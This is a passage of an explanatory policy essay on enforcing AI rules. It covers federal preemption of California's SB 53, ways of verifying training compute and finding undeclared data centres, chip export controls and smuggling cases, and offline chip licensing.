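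An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Constitution lets federal law override state law, but this normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised. The task force can argue in court that a state law interferes too much with trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. It would be even harder to win against a Californian law applied to developers based in San Francisco.

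Free speech may be a better ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeal court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report on how they moderated topics such as hate speech and misinformation. SB 53's duty to publish safety frameworks is different because it concerns the risks of a company's own technology, but a developer could still argue that the state was forcing it to speak.

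Supporters of a federal override reasonably argue for consistency. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so different tests and deadlines in 50 states could duplicate a great deal of work. The strictest large state might also set policy for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its laws. Federal agencies have classified intelligence that state investigators lack, which matters for models that can help with cyberattacks.

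These are good reasons to replace state laws with an adequate federal one, but not to remove them before it is in place. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, while SB 53 was in force and both Republican and Democratic states were investigating OpenAI. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal enforcer, developers would answer to fewer officials and have no new duties. Congress could avoid this by setting national standards and letting state attorneys general enforce them, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998.

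An override could also leave some state powers in place. The 2025 House bill exempted general laws that treat AI the same as comparable technology. It might therefore have blocked SB 53 but allowed most of Bonta's case, because unfair competition and nuisance law apply to every business. Congress could remove those claims too, as it did in 2005 when it protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

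## Verifying training compute and finding undeclared runs

Suppose a law requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, and a developer starts one without asking. The developer could use a data centre that officials know about and record the run as other work, or use one that officials don't know about.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the same distinction. Auditors must check both that the computing they can see matches what the company reports and that the company has no other computing. Officials can do well at one task and fail at the other. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, but after the Gulf War they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme.

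Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three sub-problems:

- Preventing escape, which means making sure that the chips officials already monitor don't do forbidden work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that all newly made chips go to monitored data centres.
- Detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the existing chips that nobody has declared.

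Koopmanschap and Barten wrote about international agreements, but a national licensing law has the same sub-problems. They expect the search for hidden computing capacity to fail first as dangerous models need less of it.

### Keeping a log of declared work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes how a company could account for all its computing. It proposes slowing AI development by moving computing from research that makes models more capable towards serving customers and safety research. A state enforcing training approvals would need much the same records.

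Under the proposal, the company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, convert use of different chips to a common unit, and estimate how much of the hardware was idle. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would verify the whole report.

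In the proposal's made-up example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail.

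Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit would not withstand a company that wanted to cheat. Executives could lie, employees could hide jobs from the executives, and the company could misclassify research or run it on someone else's computers. They estimate that with further measures auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat, but nobody has yet built such a system.

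Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If it means 6% of the company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might actually be using 21%. That would be a breach, but still a large cut from 66%. The same 6% matters much more under a limit on individual training runs. Suppose a company has a million chips like Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of AI hardware, and each does about 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. Six per cent of them is 60,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 48 days.

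Simpler rules are easier to audit. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Auditors would then look for any training, without having to judge what each research project was for. But companies would also have to give up harmless research.

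Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Large developers must follow their frameworks, so a company that stopped reporting could face a penalty. They suggest later moving the reports to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) already gives figures on how the company divides its computing, though no law requires Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic also plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these figures.

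### Checking the log against the machines

An auditor can start by checking the total. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips and the report covers two weeks:

50,000 x 14 x 24 = 16.8 million chip-hours

If the logged jobs add up to 15.8 million chip-hours, the company has to account for another million, enough for about 1.4 x 10^24 operations. Some chips may have been broken or waiting for work, but the auditor needs evidence that they were idle. Electricity meters can provide some, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

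Physical measurements can also roughly indicate how much training took place. *FLOP around and find out* describes a test on a machine with two Nvidia V100 chips. The tester could measure the chips' power draw, memory use and the traffic between them, but could not see the code. After calibration on training jobs in 88 configurations, the method estimated the operations in new jobs with a median error of 10.4%. With an error of that size, an inspector could tell a run of 10^25 operations from one of 10^26, but could not prove that a run of 1.05 x 10^26 crossed California's threshold. The method may also be less accurate in a data centre running many jobs at once on thousands of chips.

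A company that controls its chips might also falsify the usage figures the chips report. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) therefore measured timing and memory behaviour to look for signs of use without relying on the manufacturer's counters or the chip's built-in software. For example, if a supposedly idle chip takes unusually long to finish a small test task, it is probably doing other work too.

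An auditor can't determine from any of these measurements what the chips were computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, because the same data always produce the same hash and any change almost certainly produces a different one. The auditor keeps the hashes while the company keeps the data. Months later, the auditor can ask for the data from a particular moment, and the company can't substitute an innocent version because its hash wouldn't match.

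*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposes a complete system built around such taps. Auditors would pick recorded jobs at random and rerun them on isolated computers. Those computers would release only an answer in a format that both sides had agreed on, such as whether the job used an approved model, so the company's code and its customers' conversations would never leave the building.

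Re-running a training job to check it is difficult because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different types of chip add numbers in different orders, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) shows that the same training job can produce different weights on different chips, even with the same data in the same order. The paper proposes that the developer record how its chips rounded numbers that fell close to the line between rounding up and rounding down, so that the auditor can round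 them the same way.

Auditors don't need to repeat everything. If they check a random fraction s of the records, and k of the records come from forbidden work, the chance that they pick at least one of these is:

1 - (1 - s)^k

Inspectors who check 1% of the records have a 39% chance of finding at least one forbidden record if there are 50, and a 99% chance if there are 500. A large training run leaves many records, so a small sample should expose it, provided that a re-run reliably shows which records are false.

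Cankaya points out that a cheat who needs to stay secret fails if an auditor detects them even once. But deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty, as in Becker's model, so even an excellent audit would do little to deter cheating if the fine were California's maximum of $1 million.

False alarms could undermine the system. A record may fail to match because of a software bug, or because a cosmic ray changed one digit in a chip's memory. If auditors check a million jobs a day and one check in 100,000 goes wrong, they will get ten false alarms a day. Companies will stop cooperating if auditors treat each one as a crime, but ignoring them would let a cheat blame any mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure in which the company discloses more and more until the cause is clear. A licensing law could set a deadline for this and let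 the regulator suspend the job until the company explains the mismatch.

### Inspections and the option of switching off

Someone could bypass a tap by running a second cable around it, so Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors would continuously watch who enters the data centre and whether anyone interferes with the cabling, and that inspectors would examine random pieces of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten also list challenge inspections, in which officials can demand access to a site they suspect. If the inspectors still have doubts, they can order the operator to switch off the chips in question and check that the chips stay off. As a last resort, officials can cut the power to the whole building, which works even if every measurement has failed.

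In early December 2026, David (in Somerville) concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David, who disclaims any expertise, thinks that an international agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. If that is right, a government can already enforce a crude limit at great cost, but it lacks a reliable way to allow harmless work while blocking the rest.

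A regulator supervising domestic companies has an easier job than the one Cankaya describes. The working paper assumes two hostile governments with the world's best hackers, each afraid that the other's monitoring devices will steal its secrets. An American agency could install its own equipment in an American data centre, question the engineers under oath and prosecute anyone who lied. It could also start before all the technology was ready, using company logs and meters at first and adding taps later. Cankaya hopes the monitoring equipment will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

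### How many chips an undeclared run needs

All of these methods require officials to know where the data centre is. How hard it is to find an undeclared one depends mostly on its size, which depends in turn on the size of the run. The number of chips is:

chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip x seconds)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100-class chip does about 3.1 x 10^21 operations in that time. Allowing roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, gives these figures:

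| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| **10^26 operations** | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| **10^25 operations** | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts |
| **10^24 operations** | 320 | 0.32 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips. A secret training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would need a site of about 30 megawatts, which satellites should detect. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would need only about 3 megawatts, so satellites could miss it.

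The 10-megawatt line comes from a computer program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Larger data centres are easier to recognise largely because of their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips might fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers, which only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

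The conversion from megawatts to chips is approximate. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to allow for other computer parts, then by a second factor for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so if the building factor is 1.2, each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, and 10 megawatts supports about 6,500 chips instead of 10,000. Both figures lie between the 3,200 chips needed to reach the European threshold and the 32,000 needed to reach California's.

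Ten thousand chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 289 days, so a developer willing to wait could cross California's threshold with a site near the limit of what satellites can find. Its model would then be most of a year behind its competitors', which would matter a lot to a company but perhaps less to someone who wanted the model for a crime.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their line rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the owners in that study were not trying to hide. When an owner is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think officials can't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

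### What searchers have found so far

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how much outsiders already know. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But the data centres it had identified held only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. An official may therefore know that a company owns 500,000 chips but not which buildings they are in.

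The other 4.5 million chips include about 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China and 3.4 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster that large is very unlikely, because it would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. But a million chips could form about 300 separate clusters of 3,200, each able to complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

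A government should be able to do better than Epoch, which relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. It can order electricity companies to hand over their records, then search them for customers who use a lot of power steadily, day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ten teams that each inspected one site a day could visit 1,325 sites in 133 days, but would need more than eight years to visit 30,000.

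Electricity records also show heavy use at many sites that aren't AI data centres. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. The records are therefore most useful for deciding where to look next.

### Better algorithms and smaller runs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a run that is easy to find this year may be hard to find later. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations, and that better methods then cut the requirement to a third each year:

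| Years since the first model | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 x 10^26 | 32,000 |
| **1** | 3.3 x 10^25 | 10,700 |
| **2** | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3,600 |
| **3** | 3.7 x 10^24 | 1,200 |
| **4** | 1.2 x 10^24 | 400 |

The run drops below the 10,000-chip line soon after the first year. This would take about 20 months if the requirement only halved each year, and six months if it fell tenfold each year. Better chips add to the problem because they do more operations per watt, so a site of the same size can complete a larger run.

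Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the starting point may already be lower than that. A model that took 3 x 10^25 operations would need about 9,600 chips for 90 days, which is already just below the line. To backslashN, the disclosure seems like very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of them assume that officials will monitor every cluster large enough to be dangerous, which backslashN suspects will soon be false, if it isn't already.

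That may be too gloomy, because developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. In Dean and Larsen's example, this is why research on capabilities takes up about two-thirds of the total. Someone with 3,000 hidden chips could not repeat all of Anthropic's research, but they might not have to if the best methods had become public, since they could skip the experiments that others had already done.

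A state could try to slow improvements in algorithms. Lifland wants regulators to limit research as well as training runs, partly to avoid a sudden jump in ability when training resumes. Limiting research would also help with detection. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a third each year instead of by two-thirds, a run that began at 32,000 chips would stay above the 10,000-chip line for almost three years. Mark and Scher found that banning the publication of new methods would run into the American constitution's protection of speech. Dean and Larsen's proposed cap on the computing that companies use for research seems easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

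### Whether the visible developers are enough

Perhaps a regulator doesn't need to find small clusters, because the leading developers are few and too large to miss. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. No company could hide spending on that scale from its investors and suppliers.

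*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) supports part of this reply. It finds that greater efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given ability, but also lets those with the most computing power train a better one. The largest developers may therefore keep their lead and reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

If so, a state that watches only those companies would usually get a warning. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^27 operations to train, or 320,000 chips running for 90 days. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, it will be a little over three years before anyone can train such a model with fewer than 10,000 chips. The state could use that time to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or build a better system for finding chips. If the ability first appears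 at 10^26 operations, the state would have only about a year.

The reply is therefore strong for a law requiring frontier developers to test their models before release. Such a law can work with a short list of companies and good audits, and a listed company would find it hard to build a large secret data centre. The reply is weak, however, for a permanent ban on a particular ability. A model that helps people make biological weapons remains just as dangerous when better models exist, and the fiftieth developer to train one may be much less careful than the first. The state must eventually extend such a ban to small developers or find another defence before they catch up.

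### Finding smaller clusters

Training spread over many sites is harder to detect than training in one large data centre. Officials can still look for the chips, money and people involved, because this does not depend on spotting an unusual building.

A legislature could start by requiring anyone who controls more than a certain number of advanced chips to register how many there are and where they are kept. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a registry. Its main legal advantage is that having an unregistered cluster is itself an offence. A prosecutor would only have to show that the chips were there, even if the owner had deleted every record of what they computed.

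The registry should add up chips by owner and by customer across all sites. If it counted each building separately and started at 500 chips, a company with 400 chips in each of ten buildings would not have to register, even though its 4,000 chips could together finish a run of 10^25 operations in under 90 days. SB 53 similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The registry's threshold could also be very low. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, which could do about 5 x 10^22 operations in 90 days. A threshold that low would cover many universities and small companies, so they should have to file little more than a short form.

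Financial records are another source, though only two of the eight proposals mention them. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 3,200 chips cost $80 million, and few people can spend that much without leaving a record with a bank, an insurer or a tax office. Lenders may know much more, because a lender that takes chips as collateral wants to know exactly which ones it could seize. In 2023, for example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. But renting 320 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each costs only about $1.4 million, which would hardly stand out in a company's accounts. To find runs of that size, officials would have to rely more on the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

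People who work at a hidden site can reveal it, whatever its size. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly identified the secret nuclear plant at Natanz, and international inspectors visited it the following year. A hidden cluster needs technicians, suppliers and perhaps a landlord, any of whom might talk. However, Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

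A reward would give informants a reason to risk their careers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. Under the same terms, someone who reported a single breach of California's SB 53 would get nothing, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. A licensing law with larger fines could pay informants enough to make up for a lost career.

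These methods work better together. If registry checks, financial records and informants each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, and did so independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 - (0.7 x 0.7 x 0.7) = 66%

For a developer that expected to gain $200 million from the secret run, the fine needed for deterrence would then fall from $667 million to about $304 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because an owner careful enough to avoid one method will probably try to avoid the others.

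Tracking chips is the method most likely to keep working as training runs get smaller, because officials count every chip, however few a run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. They think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory they use.

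Officials could then compare sales with the registry. If manufacturers had delivered 500,000 chips to a country and owners had registered 480,000, someone would need to account for the other 20,000, which could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 145 days. Some of the gap would come from clerical errors and some from broken chips, so owners would also have to report the chips they scrapped or sold.

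Tracking new chips does little about the 20.2 million that already exist, though this gap matters less as they wear out or become too slow to be useful. If tracking covered every new chip, officials would have to find the older ones only once, because no new chips could reach a hidden site.

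## Controlling access to chips and cloud computing

Counting new chips helps only if officials can also control who gets them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and people who smuggle them can go to prison. This is the closest thing yet to an AI licensing law with criminal penalties, so its record is evidence of how well officials can enforce one.

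### Why chips are easier to control than software

A thief can copy a model's stolen weights any number of times but can't copy stolen chips. Anyone who wants more chips has to get them from one of a few suppliers.

The earliest stages of the AI chip supply chain have the fewest companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make its processors, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to high-speed memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could, in the worst case, halt the production of new AI chips by stopping work at a handful of sites. They think nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

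American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so an advanced chip from Taiwan can need an American licence to enter China. But a customer can lie to its supplier, even when there is only one supplier. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, repeats the widespread belief that Huawei had its Ascend 910C chip made illicitly at a TSMC factory. American rules now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the government has approved its designer or the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Commerce Department reduced the number of ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

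### Export licences and end-use checks

An exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, stating who will receive the chips and what they are for. The bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The list of sales that need a licence has changed often. The government tightened the original controls in October 2023. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction three months later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled that system and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand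 and Brazil, which have a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Licences restrict supply only as much as officials want them to. The United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the Forum post puts the possible volume at 700,000 to 900,000 chips. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so approved sales on that scale could give China more computing power than the best estimate of the total smuggled in by the end of 2025.

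After a sale, officials or the seller can carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to confirm that the chips are where they should be. Smugglers can defeat a careless check. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors, in an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, alleged that smugglers sent servers full of Nvidia chips to China and then used replicas to pass American inspections. Inspectors who only count servers would miss this. They could instead pick servers at random and have each one complete a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time. Short notice also matters, because an owner with a month's warning can borrow real servers for the day.

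### Tracking resale and location

Chips can change hands several times after the first sale, so officials need to compare what a company bought with what it still has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports said Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage or in transit, but a gap that large should prompt an investigation.

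Customs records can reveal similar gaps for a whole country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with smugglers sending more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, but it isn't proof, because countries often value or classify the same goods differently.

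Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method is less useful close to a border, and it fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a computer in Singapore.

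The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to make exporters equip advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that inspections or company attestations could qualify as well as timed signals. An attestation is only a written assurance, and a smuggler would be willing to sign a false one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require random ones.

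The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

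The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March, and supporters now want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the final text (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

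### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer that can't buy chips can rent them from a data centre in another country. This was legal for years because the Commerce Department's old opinions on cloud services also covered computing power, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law when the department issued its own rule in November. It isn't clear whether the measures Scott endorsed include the act.

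The November rule controls the chips themselves, so it does not depend on whether renting out computing power counts as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

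The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2.4 x 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European threshold for stricter duties. A developer might try to rent just under the limit from each of five data centres. The rule adds together data centres networked to work as a unified whole, which should cover a training run spread across all five, but the operators may not know that they share a customer.

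Enforcement therefore depends on the operator's identity checks. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A useful check would cover who ultimately owns a company, who is paying and what the chips are for. A new company with no website that wants 700 chips for three months deserves more questions than a university that wants 20. Smugglers can still set up a respectable front company, so officials would also need reports from different providers to notice when several small customers share an owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its existing controls without such identity checks.

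The rule also doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because a sale of chips within the United States is not an export. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would protect companies that report suspicious customers, but a company that wanted to keep a customer's business could choose not to report it.

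Parts of the rule may not survive a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable". The rule is also new, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### What smuggling shows about the chance of getting caught

Many people have smuggled chips despite facing criminal penalties throughout this period. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and would be enough to do 20 training runs of 10^26 operations each at the same time over 90 days.

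Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

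There is plenty of evidence that dealers sell controlled chips openly in China, where selling them is not illegal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for the chips on three Chinese websites. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the stock figures unreliable.

The most recent prosecution is also one of the largest. Prosecutors had already accused employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The December indictment added Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese executive accused of working on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao used his own companies to hide the real customers, and that one of these companies develops parts for Chinese missiles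 and radar. No court has yet tested these claims.

Epoch's April estimate counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together made up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the new charges, prosecutors allege that the two are connected. If they are right, Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

Nobody has measured how likely a smuggler is to be caught. Epoch assumed that investigators or journalists discover about 25% of smuggled computing power, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

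Even if smugglers have a 25% chance of being discovered, the fines may be too low. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times their original price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million of them might gain $50 million to $100 million. By Becker's formula, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to $400 million to deter this, and more if some smugglers were discovered but not punished. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million in this case. Prison may deter an executive in California but is a weak threat to a dealer who never leaves China.

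The more shipments smugglers make, the more likely they are to be discovered. If each shipment has a 2% chance of discovery, a smuggler who makes 50 has a 64% chance of being discovered at least once, and investigators can then trace the earlier shipments. This may be why the largest alleged operations have come to light. But by then they had reportedly moved tens of thousands of chips, which arrests do not recover.

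The bureau has few resources for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to control all sensitive exports, which is less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. In 2023 the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same use of shell companies and false paperwork to move chips in four federal cases since 2025. With more staff, the bureau could look for this pattern before a shipment leaves.

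On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, and he blamed the smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain.

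Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Scott asked whether the country could trust such companies without "perpetual oversight", and Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about the problem to protect profits, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. They also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Even if Huang's defence is true, it shows a weakness in the law. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so it can follow the rules on its own sales while its chips reach China through other sellers. A seller also earns the same from a smuggler as from an honest buyer, so it has little reason to investigate beyond what the law requires.

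The controls have still had some effect. Chinese buyers pay far more for smuggled chips, and the smuggled total is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Controls that let this much through can greatly slow a national industry, but they do much less to stop a single dangerous training run, which might need only 32,000 chips. The record also overstates how hard it would be to enforce a law on the leading American developers, which are much easier to watch than front companies in several countries.

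### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Fines and prison can only deter a smuggler. A chip that stopped working without official permission would make the smuggling pointless. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip would have a limited allowance of computing:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number, a counter and the licensing authority's public key, which can check the authority's signatures but can't create them.
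2. When the allowance runs low, the owner asks the authority for a renewal and shows that it still has the chip.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a short message, such as permission for chip 48213 to perform another 10^21 operations.
4. The owner passes the message to the chip. The chip never has to contact the authority, which is why the method is called offline.
5. The chip checks the signature and rejects any message that is meant for another chip or that it has already used.
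6. The chip adds the new allowance to its counter and counts down as it works. At zero it stops until the owner supplies another renewal.

An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days at 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. If smugglers stole 10,000 chips with full allowances, they could perform at most 10^25 operations before every chip stopped. With year-long allowances, they could perform more than 10^26. Short allowances are therefore safer against theft, but they also mean that a fault at the authority could soon shut down hospitals and banks that depend on the chips.

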